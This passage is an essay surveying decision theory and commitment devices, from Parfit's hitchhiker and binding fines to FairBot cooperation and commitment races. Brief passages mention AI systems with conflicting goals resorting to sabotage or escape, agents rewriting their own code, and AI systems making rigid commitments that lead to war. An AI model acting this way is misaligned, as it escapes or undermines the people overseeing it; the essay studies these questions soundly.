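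They prove that if these responses vary smoothly, a policy π survives act-by-act causal reasoning exactly when

∂E[U | π] / ∂π(*a*) ≤ 0 for every act *a*.

The left side is the rate at which the policy's ex ante value changes as the agent shifts his probabilities slightly towards *a*. The best policy always passes the test because no shift can improve it. So a follower of CDT with suitable beliefs never has a reason to abandon the best policy once he expects to follow it. But the test covers only small changes, so worse policies can pass too.

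Their example shows how much worse the result can be. Dorothea and her twin Theodora have been caught robbing a bank, and each can stay silent or testify. Dorothea gets 3 if Theodora stays silent, plus 2 if Dorothea testifies. The police wake Theodora twice, drugging her so that she doesn't remember the first time, and she counts as silent only if she stays silent both times. Each time, she acts as if she had simulated Dorothea three times. With probability 5/6 she does what most of the simulations did, and otherwise she does the opposite.

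| Dorothea's chance of staying silent | Her expected payoff | Does the policy pass? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 | Yes |
| about 0.36 | 1.68 | Yes |
| about 0.88 | 2.19 | Yes |
| 1 | 2.08 | No |

The third policy in the table is Dorothea's best. Always testifying also passes, because if all three simulations would testify, changing one of them cannot change the majority. Staying silent could then only make things worse for her, just as a lone payer in the invented variant only loses $100. A 0.36 chance of silence is the worst policy, but it also passes because the slope is zero at the bottom of a smooth curve, so a tiny shift in either direction makes almost no difference.

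Cooper and colleagues extend the result to agents who make different observations, such as heads and tails. The test then changes what the agent does after one observation while holding the rest of the policy fixed. This is enough to solve the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the heads self thinks it is equally likely to be the real agent or a simulation that Omega runs after the coin lands tails. Paying costs $100 if it is real and wins the tails self $10,000 if it is a simulation, for an expected gain of $4,950, so "never pay" fails the test. But "never pay" still passes in the invented variant, because if only one self pays, neither wins anything.

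The result also depends on the predictor's response changing smoothly with the agent's probability of paying. The response would jump if, for example, the predictor rewarded an agent who is certain to pay but gave nothing to one who would pay 99.9% of the time. Cooper and colleagues prove that when such jumps are possible, there is at least one problem in which CDT does not support the best policy under any reasonable beliefs about which self the agent is. Beliefs are reasonable, roughly, if the agent gives some credence to being any exact copy of itself that might exist, and none to being in a situation that its policy rules out. The proofs also assume that the selves and copies randomise independently, and they show that this assumption cannot be dropped. When several policies pass the test, it does not tell the agent how to reach the best one.

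### Selves that come one after another

*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes two natural ways to extend EDT to agents who make a series of choices. An agent can treat only his next act as evidence about the world, or he can treat his whole future policy as evidence, including what he would do in situations that will never arise. The distinction disappears for CDT, because a CDT agent doesn't treat his own future acts as evidence.

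Counting the whole policy as evidence can mislead an agent, even though it might seem to take proper account of his counterfactual selves. Suppose a parasite makes its hosts fond of cats. The agent may later meet a kitten, and for a fee he can first have a doctor test him and remove the parasite. An agent who counts his whole policy as evidence takes the fact that he would not pet the kitten as a sign that he is healthy, so he skips the doctor. An agent who counts only his next act as evidence sees the doctor, which is the better choice.

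Evaluating a whole policy also doesn't ensure that later selves will follow it. Everitt and colleagues define theories that recommend only policies the agent would still choose at each later step. For example, an agent might plan to do something bizarre if it rains, hoping that the plan will be evidence against rain. The agent would drop this plan once it was raining, so the theories never recommend it. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can look inside the closed box before choosing. Followers of both versions of EDT refuse to look, for the same reason that they would pay for a blindfold if both boxes were transparent.

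### One decision or many?

A follower of UDT does well in the invented variant because he chooses for both selves at once. He compares the four policies in the table and adopts "pay either way". He has to compare complete policies because if he chose only what to do on heads, while holding fixed what he would do on tails, he could still settle on never paying.

FDT also treats the selves' choices as one decision, but it does so because the same procedure produces both. That procedure can still give different outputs for heads and tails, since they are different inputs. A follower of FDT therefore needs to know how his choice on tails would change if his choice on heads were different. Yudkowsky and Soares have no settled account of how to work this out.

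Someone might instead regard the choices as separate but correlated. On this view, the heads self can pay in the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma without evaluating policies or caring about the tails self. Its choice is evidence of what it would have done on tails, since the side of a coin should matter no more than the colour of the walls in two prisoners' rooms. Let c be the amount by which paying on heads raises the probability that the agent would have paid on tails. The heads self then gains by paying if

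c × $10,000 > T.

When T is $100, a correlation above 1% is enough. If Omega instead asks for $9,000 on heads and still only $100 on tails, the correlation must exceed 90%. But it has probably fallen, because many people who would pay $100 would not pay $9,000. UDT still recommends paying on heads because, before the coin flip, that policy costs $4,500 on average and brings in $5,000 on average from the reward on tails. The two views therefore agree when temptation is low but can disagree when it is high.

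Even a trivial difference between selves can matter to a follower of causal decision theory (CDT). Cooper and colleagues point out that if twins in a prisoner's dilemma wear differently coloured shoes, each may be certain which twin she is. Causal reasoning then no longer supports cooperation, because she sees no chance that she is the other twin.

### How small failure rates compound

Treating the selves' choices as one decision settles what they should all do, but each self still has to follow through. Suppose Omega's game has 100 equally likely situations instead of two. Omega asks for $100 in whichever one arises, and pays $10,000 only if the agent would have paid in all 100. If each self has a 1% chance of failing to pay, and the failures are independent, the probability that all of them would pay is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37.

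| Failure rate in each situation | Probability that all 100 selves would pay | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.99 | $9,800 |
| 0.1% | 0.90 | $8,948 |
| 1% | 0.37 | $3,561 |
| 5% | 0.006 | −$36 |

The policy breaks even at a failure rate of about 4.5%. Above that, even a perfectly reliable self would have no reason to pay, because some other self has probably already lost the reward. Small failure rates do this much damage because Omega's rule is all-or-nothing. If Omega instead paid $100 for each situation in which the agent would have paid, a 1% failure rate would reduce the average reward by only 1%, to $9,900.

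The calculation also depends on the failures being independent. If the selves really do decide as one, a single flaw could cause all the failures, and an agent with a 1% chance of having that flaw would have a 0.99 probability of paying in all 100 situations. But an agent who pays in 99 situations and always refuses in the hundredth also has an average failure rate of 1%, and he never gets the reward. Failures are likely to cluster this way when T varies, because the agent is most likely to refuse where T is largest. Someone who watched only the situations that arose would see him pay 99 times out of 100, while Omega would also consider what he would do in the hundredth.

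## What could make an agent keep its commitment?

Agents are most likely to break their commitments when the temptation is largest, so a commitment mechanism has to work then too. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have proposed mechanisms that range from forfeiting a deposit to publishing one's source code. Some fail once T passes a certain size, while others work at any T but need something the hitchhiker doesn't have in the desert.

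### Binding devices

In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1982) described a hotel guest who knows he will want to watch the late film, so he asks for a room without a television. This removes the option. Other devices leave the option open but attach a penalty to it, as when someone bets that he won't smoke.

A fine of k holds an agent to his commitment only while T, his gain from breaking it, is below k. The limit is lower if he might avoid the fine. An agent who expects to pay a $2,000 fine only half the time will break his commitment for any gain over $1,000.

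It is hard to make k large. Schelling noted that a smoker who bets with a real friend stands to lose respect rather than money. If he bets a large sum with anyone else, he probably won't have to pay, because the bet isn't legally enforceable. Giving the money to a third party beforehand would help, but he can't hand over more than he has. Suppose the hitchhiker owns $200,000 and could somehow pledge all of it in the desert. The pledge would easily hold him to a $1,000 fare, but it would not make him turn down the enemy's $50 million.

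Private resolutions are also hard to enforce because American law, as Schelling described it, does not let anyone make a contract with himself. A man who promises himself never to smoke can release himself whenever he wants a cigarette. He can agree with a weight-loss clinic that it gets no fee if it lets him leave early, but the clinic can't hold him once he asks to go. Schelling wondered whether the state should enforce such vows, perhaps by giving the police a permanent warrant to search a former smoker's home. One difficulty is that somebody has to want the vow enforced. A lender will complain if he isn't repaid, but nobody else loses anything when a man skips his morning push-ups.

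Schelling also worried that once people could bind themselves, others would insist that they do it. He mentioned a Los Angeles judge who offered probation to a mother convicted of welfare fraud on condition that she agree to be sterilised.

A fine is also expensive when it fails to work. Abramowicz and Ayers (2010), in *Compensating Commitments*, imagine a dieter who has a 10% chance of losing thirty pounds in a year, or a 40% chance if he must forfeit $10,000 for failing. With the forfeit, he still has a 60% chance of failing, so he loses $6,000 on average. Since the arrangement raises his chance of success by 30 percentage points, it is worthwhile only if losing the weight is worth more than $20,000 to him.

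They suggest that the dieter sell the right to collect the forfeit. An investor should be willing to pay almost $6,000 for a 60% chance of receiving $10,000. The dieter keeps this payment whether or not he loses the weight, so he still has $10,000 at stake. The sale also gives the investor a reason to collect, which nobody had with Schelling's private vows. But the investor now profits if the dieter fails, so it would be worth spending up to $10,000 to tempt him. If the investor offers the dieter $9,000 to give up, the fine is in effect only $1,000.

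A device that removes the option to break a commitment works at any T, provided nobody undoes it. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens and survive, so he had his men tie him to the mast, where he couldn't steer towards them however much he wanted to. He also told the men to put wax in their ears, because otherwise they would have faced the same temptation while enforcing his commitment.

Some AI safety researchers want people to be able to make credible promises to AI systems, so that a system whose goals conflict with ours has a better option than sabotage or escape. Critics reply that this would favour the systems best at manipulating people, and that individual researchers might make deals on their own.

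### Valuing one's word

If an agent cares about keeping his word, the guilt or loss of self-respect he would feel on breaking it can deter him as a fine would. Let k now be how bad that feeling would be for him, and let T be what he would gain apart from it by breaking his word. He pays the driver as long as T is below k. Nobody has to sue him, and he can behave this way while following CDT, as Greene's guilty traveller does.

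Guilt towards a driver who saved one's life is easy to understand, but it is less clear why a promise to oneself should carry any weight. *Resolutions and Rational Bootstrapping* (2009) looks for a reason in the future benefits of keeping such a promise. A person benefits from being able to trust his later selves to do what he has resolved to do, and he risks losing that trust each time he gives in.

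Suppose a man expects to make 50 more resolutions, and being able to rely on each one is worth $100 to him. If breaking his word today would destroy all his trust in himself, k is $5,000. As he gets older and has fewer resolutions left, k shrinks. It may also shrink when T is unusually large. If he gives in to an offer of $50 million, he learns that he can't resist $50 million, but he has little reason to doubt that he will go running tomorrow. The wish to keep trusting himself therefore works best against small, recurring temptations and is weakest against a huge one that he will face only once.

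Some philosophers think that a resolution is itself a reason to act, whatever it does for the agent's future. *The Normative Power of Resolutions* compares the reasons that resolutions give to those that promises give, and Bales and Handfield (2021) argue that resolutions can give reasons, against a near-consensus that they can't. An obvious objection is that the person who receives a promise can usually release the person who made it, so an agent could release himself from his own resolution. Even if a resolution does give him a reason, a large enough T will outweigh it unless that reason overrides all others.

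Anyone who knows an agent's k can get him to break his commitment by offering k + 1. This may do the hitchhiker in the desert little harm. Suppose he would pay his $1,000 fare unless someone offered him more than $5,000 not to, and there is a 5% chance that such a person is waiting in town. He is still 95% reliable, so a driver whose trip costs $20 will pick him up. Having such a limit does much more harm if an enemy can seek him out, or if he plays Omega's game with 100 situations, where a single refusal loses the whole reward.

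### A rule with no price

Yudkowsky argued that some commitments should be kept no matter how much there is to gain by breaking them. His forum post *Prices or Bindings?* (2008) opens with Knut Haukelid, one of four saboteurs who sank a Norwegian civilian ferry during the Second World War, killing eighteen people, because it was carrying deuterium for the German atomic weapons programme. Yudkowsky thought that if Haukelid had given up his integrity, he had at least done so for something very important, while other people give up theirs for almost nothing. He suspected that even a very large gain might not be enough to justify giving it up.

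Yudkowsky's main example is a serial killer who goes to confession and says he plans to kill again. Yudkowsky thinks the priest should not turn him in. The killer came only because he knew a priest never reveals a confession, and his visit gives the priest a chance to talk him out of killing again. He would not have gone to a psychiatrist, who might break confidentiality "just this once".

Yudkowsky then imagines a confessor without religious beliefs. A man tells the confessor that tomorrow he will wipe out the human species with something he has made in his laboratory. Yudkowsky likens this to a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The man cooperates first, by confessing, because he expects the confessor to cooperate by keeping the secret. The confessor can now betray him without being harmed for it at any later meeting. But if the man had expected betrayal, he would have kept quiet, and nobody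 would have had the chance to dissuade him.

Some invented figures show why the number of lives at stake may not matter. Suppose one plotter in ten would confess to someone who never tells, and the confessor can talk one in five of those out of the plot. A confessor who always keeps the secret then prevents 2% of plots. Suppose reporting a plot stops it 95% of the time, but nobody confesses to a confessor who would report it, so that confessor prevents none. Once a plotter has confessed, reporting him raises the chance of saving everyone from 20% to 95%. If V is the value of the lives at stake, the gain from reporting, T, is 0.75V, while the policy of secrecy is worth 0.02V per plot. Both grow in proportion to V, so if secrecy is the better policy when six people might die, it is also the better policy when eight billion might.

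This depends on how well plotters can predict what the confessor will do. If more than about 2.1% of them would confess to someone who was going to report them, reporting would prevent more than 2% of the plots and would be the better policy. Real plotters may well be that careless. MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Prices or Bindings?*, reopened the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, and a commenter there, DanielLC, argued that Yudkowsky would break his word to save the world. DanielLC thought a follower of UDT keeps the secret only when the person confessing is rational enough for secrecy to offer the best chance of saving everyone. Another commenter concluded that this would mean betraying people who weren't clever enough to see it coming. The confessor would then have to judge how clever the plotter is at a moment when he badly wants to report him.

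Yudkowsky's own examples also support different conclusions. He did not condemn Haukelid, who killed civilians when he sank a ferry carrying deuterium to stop a nuclear bomb from being built. But if Haukelid had been able to board the ferry only by promising not to harm it, a rule of keeping promises whatever the stakes would have required him to leave the deuterium alone.

A more basic difficulty is that the rule describes what the confessor will do but not why he would do it. The priest believes that God forbids him to tell, and his church would condemn him if he did. Yudkowsky admitted that the hard part would be finding an equally strong reason for people without that belief. He also recognised that the confessor must both be and appear trustworthy, and suggested that he might one day swear his oath under a brain scanner that detects lies. A scanner might reveal a disposition to keep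 the secret, but it would not give the confessor one. Until something gives him that disposition, his announcement that he would let the world end rather than break his word shows only that he approves of keeping it.

### Not reopening the question

An agent might also keep his commitment by never asking himself whether to break it. In *Bibliography*, an annotated list of his own writings, Holton summarises his account of resolve from *Rational Resolve* (2004). He starts from evidence that temptation changes people's beliefs as well as their desires, and not always irrationally. A man who has given up smoking may come to believe that one more cigarette won't hurt. If he still refuses it, he seems to be acting against what he now thinks best. Holton answers that the man can rationally decline to reconsider both what to do and what it would be best to do. He would change his mind if he thought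 about it, but because he doesn't, he never acts against his judgement.

In the lecture handout *Strength of Will*, Holton (2009) distinguishes keeping a resolution without reconsidering it from reconsidering it, concluding that one should give it up, and keeping it anyway. Someone who does the latter is irrational. To show that it can be sensible to leave a question closed, Holton describes the captain of a ship under attack. She knows from her instruments that the attacker is somewhere within a 30-degree arc. She could calculate its exact position and fire a single missile, but she expects more attacks and needs her attention for them. She therefore decides to fire a barrage across the whole arc when the best moment comes. She knows that she would change the plan if she stopped to recalculate, but it is still a good plan because she isn't going to stop.

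The captain is Holton's counterexample to a principle he calls Strong Link, which forbids forming an intention that a person would rationally revise if they reconsidered it. The example does not refute a weaker principle, which forbids only intentions that a person expects it will be rational to reconsider and revise. In Kavka's toxin puzzle, the strong principle implies that nobody should intend to drink the toxin, because anyone who reconsidered in the afternoon would pour it away. Under the weak principle, a person may intend to drink it if it would be rational for them not to reconsider. Holton grants that people may be unable to form such an intention, but he denies that this would make forming it irrational, and he asks how we would bring up children in a world full of toxin puzzles.

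He thinks we already do something similar with promises. We teach children not to reconsider what to do once they have promised something or knowingly led someone to rely on them, and he suggests that this may be a central moral skill. A hitchhiker brought up this way would walk to the cash machine and pay without considering whether he had to. This explains more clearly than McClennen's account of resolute choice how the hitchhiker could carry out his plan. It is also less demanding, since he need not compare the two options and then choose the one that leaves him worse off.

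Holton pairs an intention to act with a second intention not to reconsider, but *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016) objects that temptation can undermine the second as easily as the first. A man who wants a cigarette badly enough will also want to reconsider whether he may have one. Some philosophers replace the second intention with a desire. *Resolution and Resolve* (2023) argues that temptation undermines this desire too, because it makes the reasons for giving in so vivid that the reasons against won't be enough. Refusing to reconsider also doesn't help someone who lights a cigarette without reconsidering at all.

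Holton thinks sticking to a resolution takes effort. According to a review of his book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he cites evidence that this effort uses up willpower just as physical resistance uses up muscular energy. Psychologists have since had trouble reproducing experiments of this kind. If he is right, though, an agent could resist a temptation at first but give in if it lasts all day.

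Whether a large T is itself a reason to reconsider depends on why the agent closed the question. The captain left hers closed to save time, but that reason disappears when the stakes are high enough, since $50 million is worth a few minutes' thought. The smoker has a better reason. He expects to think badly when he wants a cigarette, and a stronger craving will probably distort his judgement more, so he has even more reason not to trust it. But the hitchhiker's judgement in town isn't distorted, and he is correct if he calculates that refusing to pay would make him $50,001,000 richer.

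The hitchhiker could say that he doesn't reopen the question because people who would don't get lifts. This is true, but it is a reason to be someone who doesn't reconsider, and a follower of CDT will answer that this reason stopped mattering when the hitchhiker reached town. He can't consider that answer without reopening the question. So in practice the mechanism protects him as long as nothing makes him stop and think, and an offer of $50 million very likely would.

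### Self-modification

If a follower of CDT could rewrite his own decision-making in the desert, CDT would recommend that he stop following it, at least when deciding whether to pay fares. He would compare the effects of keeping his current decision rule with the effects of replacing it. Replacing it would change what the driver sees when she looks at him, which would cause her to pick him up.

The change could be small for a program. Before deliberating, the program checks its memory for a decision it has already made about its situation. It carries out that decision if it finds one and otherwise deliberates as before. The size of T then makes no difference in the situations covered, because the program no longer compares keeping the commitment with breaking it. The new rule must also cover any further rewriting, because an agent that used the rule to decide whether to pay but CDT to decide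 whether to edit itself would delete the stored decision as soon as it reached town. The main drawback is that any mistake in the stored decision also becomes permanent.

The rewritten agent's new rule still can't affect a prediction that someone has already made. Meacham found the same limitation in binding devices. Suppose an agent rewrites itself on Tuesday and later faces two Newcomb problems, each with $1,000 in the open box and a predictor who is right 99% of the time. One predictor made her forecast on Monday and the other on Wednesday.

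| When the predictor made her forecast | What the rewritten agent does | Its expected winnings |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Takes both boxes | $11,000 |
| Wednesday | Takes the closed box | $990,000 |

The problems differ only in their dates. An agent that had always been disposed to take one box would expect $990,000 from each. The Tuesday agent knows this but has no reason to extend its new rule to Monday's predictor, because by causal reasoning doing so would only lose it $1,000. Agents that follow UDT or FDT don't have this limitation, because they don't consider whether the forecast came before or after they adopted their theory.

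Whether an agent will rewrite itself to keep a commitment depends on when the forecast is made, not on when the other events happen. In Nesov's counterfactual mugging, suppose Omega has tossed the coin but has not yet examined the agent, who doesn't know how the coin landed. The agent will rewrite itself to pay, because Omega's forecast will depend on its new code. If Omega examined the agent the day before, the agent will leave itself unchanged.

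One reply is that this gap hardly matters for people, because we mostly judge each other by what we are like now. The driver looks at the traveller's face as he stands by the road, so a man who became trustworthy last week will get his lift. The driver's decision doesn't rest on a forecast made before the traveller was born, as the decision to put money in the box does. The reply seems right about the desert and about most promises, but it is less convincing where people rely on old records. If a parole board goes by a prisoner's file from ten years ago, he can't improve that file by reforming today. Even then, the board wants to know what he will do after his release, so it has reason to look for newer evidence.

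For people, the harder part is changing their own dispositions. Parfit's householder needed a drug to do it. Most people have to rely on habits, which take years to form, and a traveller dying of thirst doesn't have that long.

### Programs that can read each other

The driver has to infer the traveller's disposition from his face. If he were a computer program, she could read his code. A program that pays on reaching town would satisfy her, and she could check it without any special logic. The problem is harder when two agents each want to cooperate only if the other will.

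Suppose each player in a prisoner's dilemma submits a program, which receives the other program's source code and then chooses. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues describe the simplest solution, which they credit to earlier work by Howard and McAfee. The program cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself, and otherwise betrays the other player. Moshe Tennenholtz, who found the same solution in 2004, called the result a program equilibrium because neither player can gain by submitting a different program.

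In Gauthier's model, each player gets C if both cooperate and N if neither does, and a player who exploits a cooperator gets D, where D > C > N. If both submit the copying program, each gets C. If one of them submits a program that defects instead, the codes don't match, so the other program defects too and he gets N. He can't get D by switching programs, so the equilibrium holds however large D is.

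But the copying program cooperates with almost no other program. Two versions written in different programming languages would betray each other, even if they otherwise behaved identically. Having each program run the other's code to see what it does wouldn't solve this, because the two would simulate each other forever.

Barasz and colleagues instead study a program called FairBot, which looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. If FairBot finds a proof, it cooperates, and otherwise it betrays the other program. FairBot never cooperates with a program that betrays it, as long as its proof system proves only true statements. The outcome is less obvious when two FairBots meet, because each one's choice depends on the other's, and mutual cooperation and mutual betrayal both look consistent.

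The answer comes from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Let P be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot", and let □P mean "there is a proof of P". The argument has three steps:

1. If there is a proof of P, FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes P true. This follows from FairBot's code, so the system can prove □P → P.
2. Löb's theorem holds that if a system can prove □P → P, it can also prove P.
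3. So there is a proof of P. Each FairBot finds it and cooperates.

The first step only establishes what would happen if a proof existed, so the second step is the surprising one. Löb's theorem implies that a proof system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" only when it can already prove the statement itself. Because FairBot cooperates when it finds a proof that the other will cooperate, the system can prove that conditional for cooperation but not for betrayal. This difference breaks the apparent tie between the two outcomes.

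Two FairBots will also cooperate if their code differs, even if they use different languages or, within limits, different systems of proof. Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B be "the second cooperates with the first". A proof of either statement makes the other true, so a proof of both would make both true, and Löb's theorem again implies that both are true. A real program can't search through infinitely many proofs, but Barasz and colleagues note that a program checking every proof up to a fixed length will also cooperate if the limit is high enough.

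None of this depends on the size of the temptation. The derivation in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) assumes only the order of the payoffs, with exploitation paying more than mutual cooperation, which pays more than mutual betrayal. FairBot's code doesn't use the payoffs, so it does the same thing whether betrayal would pay an extra dollar or an extra billion. The players who submit the programs do care about the payoffs, but as with the copying program, a player who submits a treacherous program against FairBot gets N rather than D.

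This result assumes that each player runs the program he submitted. Once he has seen that the other program will cooperate, he would like to replace his own with one that betrays it. Readable code therefore doesn't remove the need for a binding device, because something still has to prevent the switch. Suppose a player can switch programs undetected with probability s, and that the other program betrays him if it detects the switch. Switching gains him nothing on average as long as

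sD + (1 − s)N < C,

which simplifies to

D < N + (C − N)/s.

If N is 1, C is 2 and one switch in a hundred succeeds, the players can trust each other until D reaches 101, or 1,001 if one in a thousand succeeds. The size of the temptation stops mattering only when s is zero. The same limit applies to programs that usually run the opponent's code and copy its choice, but cooperate outright with a small probability s to avoid endless simulation. Someone who always betrays such a program gets D with probability s and N the rest of the time.

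FairBot also has a weakness that does not involve cheating. It could get D by betraying a program that cooperates with everyone, but it cooperates instead. Barasz and colleagues prefer PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it and, in a slightly stronger system, that the program would betray an opponent that always betrays. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, and exploits unconditional cooperators. So an agent that commits to cooperating whatever the other player does gains nothing from that commitment against PrudentBot, whereas an agent that cooperates only with cooperators gets C.

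Barasz and colleagues do not claim to have shown that intelligent agents will cooperate in practice. Their setting requires a perfectly reliable exchange of source code and possibly impractical amounts of computation. They think people's ability to read each other is only very slightly analogous to this setting. They think governments and corporations may be closer, but that applying the results to them would not be straightforward either. No program is best against every opponent, because someone could always write an opponent that rewards or punishes an arbitrary feature of that program's code.

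### How large a temptation each mechanism survives

In the table, k is the fine or the value an agent places on its word, and s is the chance of switching programs undetected.

| Mechanism | Main cost | Temptation it survives |
|---|---|---|
| A fine that the agent is sure to pay | The forfeit, whenever the fine fails to deter | Below k |
| Removing the option | No way back if the commitment was a mistake | Any, unless someone restores the option |
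| Valuing one's word | Guilt, or lost trust in oneself, after a lapse | Below k, which may shrink for rare, large temptations |
| A rule with no price | Disasters that breaking the rule would have prevented | Any, if the agent really has the disposition |
| Not reopening the question | Missing good reasons to change course | Any that doesn't make the agent stop and think |
| Self-modification | Permanent mistakes | Any, if the prediction comes after the change, but none if it came before |
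| Readable source code | Heavy computation and a reliable exchange of code | Any if s is zero, otherwise T below (C − N)(1 − s)/s |

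## Should a commitment give way to what its maker did not foresee?

Suppose the rescued traveller discovers that enemies in town will kill him unless he leaves the country tonight. A ticket costs $100, which is all the money he has, so he can save his life only by breaking his promise to give that money to the driver.

A follower of UDT asks which policy looked best in the desert. Let P be the probability, as the traveller judged it there, that he would need the $100 to survive in town. If the driver always predicts correctly, someone who would refuse to pay is certain to die in the desert, while someone who would always pay dies with probability P. Always paying is better whenever P is below 1, so the traveller pays and his enemies kill him.

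But he could also have a policy of paying unless he needs the money to stay alive. Whether this policy is better depends on what the driver requires before she lets him in. In the table, P is 1% and she reads his policy perfectly.

| What the driver requires | His chance of survival if he always pays | His chance of survival if he pays except to save his life |
|---|---|---|
| That he would pay in every situation he might find in town | 99% | 0% |
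| That he will pay in the situation he actually finds | 99% | 99% |
| That she can expect a profit | 99% | 100% |

The driver in the second row can foresee the enemies. When they are waiting, she leaves behind a traveller who would keep his money, and he dies of thirst instead. The driver in the third row spends $20 on the trip and expects $99 from him, so the trip is still worthwhile to her despite the exception. Only the strict driver in the first row gives him a reason to commit to paying even when it would cost him his life.

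The argument for paying also depends on what the traveller believed in the desert. If he never thought about enemies, or if 1% was a foolish estimate, the argument gives him little guidance.

### Bad luck, blind spots and mistakes

If the traveller knew about his enemies, reasonably put the chance of meeting them at 1% and then met them, he was unlucky. His calculation in the desert already included this outcome, so under the policy rule meeting them gives him no reason to change his mind.

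It may instead never have occurred to him that anyone in town wanted to kill him. In that case his calculation left the possibility out, rather than treating it as very unlikely. He can ask what he would have decided if he had thought of it, but to answer he must now choose a probability for it, and he had none when he made the commitment.

He may also have made a mistake. Perhaps he knew that a gang kills everyone who arrives by the desert road without $100 for protection, but didn't realize when he agreed to the fare that always paying would kill him as surely as thirst. Under the policy rule, he should follow the policy that was best given what he knew in the desert, which isn't always the one he thought was best.

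The traveller may also be wrong about the deal itself, for example if he misheard a driver who would have liked $100 but would have taken him for nothing. If he values his life at $1,000,000 and can't ask her to repeat herself, committing to pay is worthwhile unless he is more than 99.99% sure that the lift is free. His commitment can still exempt him from paying if he later learns that the lift was free. This exception doesn't reduce his chance of a lift, because it applies only to drivers who would have picked him up anyway. The exception for enemies is dangerous with a strict driver because her decision depends on whether he makes it.

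### A digit of pi

It is harder to say what an agent should treat as its earlier beliefs when the new information is mathematical. Omega could play Nesov's game with the trillionth binary digit of pi instead of a coin. A 1 counts as tails, so Omega asks for the $100, and a 0 counts as heads. An agent who hasn't calculated the digit can treat both values as equally likely, so a policy of paying is worth $4,950, as before. Then Omega asks for the money, and the agent checks that the digit is 1.

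Unlike the result of a coin toss, a digit of pi could not have been different. If the agent judges policies using all the mathematics he now knows, paying only loses him $100. If he sets that knowledge aside, paying still looks like a good policy. UDT doesn't specify how much of his present knowledge to set aside.

One compromise is to set aside observations but keep the results of calculations. An agent who did this would refuse to pay in the pi game, and would never have a reason to avoid thinking. But the boundary between observation and calculation isn't sharp. Someone who reads the digit of pi off a screen makes an observation and learns a mathematical fact at the same time.

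Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) makes the question more uncomfortable by having Omega return every week to ask for another $100, based on the same coin toss or digit of pi. By the hundredth week the agent has paid $10,000, and would have received $1,000,000 had the result been different. The ratio of payment to possible reward never changes, so under UDT the agent should keep paying forever. Demski suspected that many readers who would pay in the first week would feel like fools by the hundredth, and he offered the digit of pi version to anyone who still felt comfortable.

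He also argued that UDT can prevent an agent from learning. To find out what world it lives in, an agent must first take many possibilities seriously, and an agent using UDT keeps giving weight to those it has since ruled out. His example is an agent that initially thinks it equally likely to end up on Earth or in Lizard World, where lizards reward anyone whose policy is to refuse to pay Omega on Earth. If the reward is $20,000, refusing is worth $10,000 at the start, while paying is worth only $2,475. The agent therefore refuses on Earth even when it is certain that it will never meet a lizard.

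Demski considered a rule under which the agent eventually takes every fact into account, for example by judging policies by its beliefs from a year earlier. It would then pay the weekly $100 for about a year, losing some $5,200, before stopping. He did not claim that every rational agent must follow such a rule. An imaginary opponent in his essay objects that the agent would have an incentive to rewrite itself to stop updating. Demski replied that he knew of no proof that agents following UDT would leave their own decision-making unchanged. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) have since sketched basic results on when agents keep their properties over time, for several versions of UDT. But an agent could keep its decision theory and still have started from beliefs it shouldn't have trusted.

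### Committing before thinking

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, explained why an agent can end up worse off by waiting to commit until it has thought everything through, even though early commitments can rest on ignorance or bad reasoning. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. If one throws his steering wheel out of the window and the other sees it, the other has to swerve. An agent that cares only about future consequences gives in to credible commitments it learns about, so two such agents each want to commit first.

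Suppose a driver gets 0 if only the other swerves, −1 if only he swerves and −10 if they crash. If he expects to end up swerving if he waits, he gains by throwing out his steering wheel now, as long as there is less than a 10% chance that the other driver is doing the same unseen. But if both drivers act on this reasoning, they are certain to crash.

What matters in the race is how much each agent has learned about the other when it commits, not necessarily how fast it commits. Thinking about an opponent can reveal what the opponent has committed to, so an agent may want to commit before it has thought much. In an example from *The Commitment Races problem*, two AI systems each resolve early to punish anyone who bullies them, but they disagree slightly about what counts as bullying. One defines a fair split by the Nash solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other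 uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have got.

Suppose the systems have 100 units to divide and the first can use no more than 50. The Nash solution gives each 50, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the first 33.3 and the second 66.7. The first system demands its Nash share and the second demands its Kalai-Smorodinsky share, so their demands add up to 116.7, and each regards the other as a bully. When they meet years later, they go to war, although either standard would have given both a good share.

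Kokotajlo was not certain this was a big problem. People seldom make such devastating commitments, but he thought an AI system could make one just by altering its code. He had once resolved to be updateless, and was later glad that he had been unable to commit to anything at the time. Schmied nevertheless invited readers of *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* to make their general commitment right away and work out later what it covers. One commenter wondered whether he had just committed himself to always saying $9 when dividing $10 with someone.

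Becoming updateless does not stop the race. Martín Soto argued in 2024 that an agent following UDT must still decide in advance how much its actions should depend on what it learns about others. Responding to what it learns lets it swerve for an opponent who will never swerve, but others can exploit its willingness to do so. Ignoring that information prevents this exploitation but risks a crash. Which policy looks better depends on the agent's starting beliefs about whom it will meet, and agents with different beliefs may adopt policies that clash. The agent also can't study all the evidence before deciding how much to use, because that decision would itself depend on the evidence.

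Yudkowsky replied that an updateless agent never needs to fear information, because it reacts to what it learns as its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but pointed out that past selves with different beliefs would want different reactions. He also doubted that greater intelligence would solve the problem, since a Go program that improves gets better at beating people but not at beating a copy of itself.

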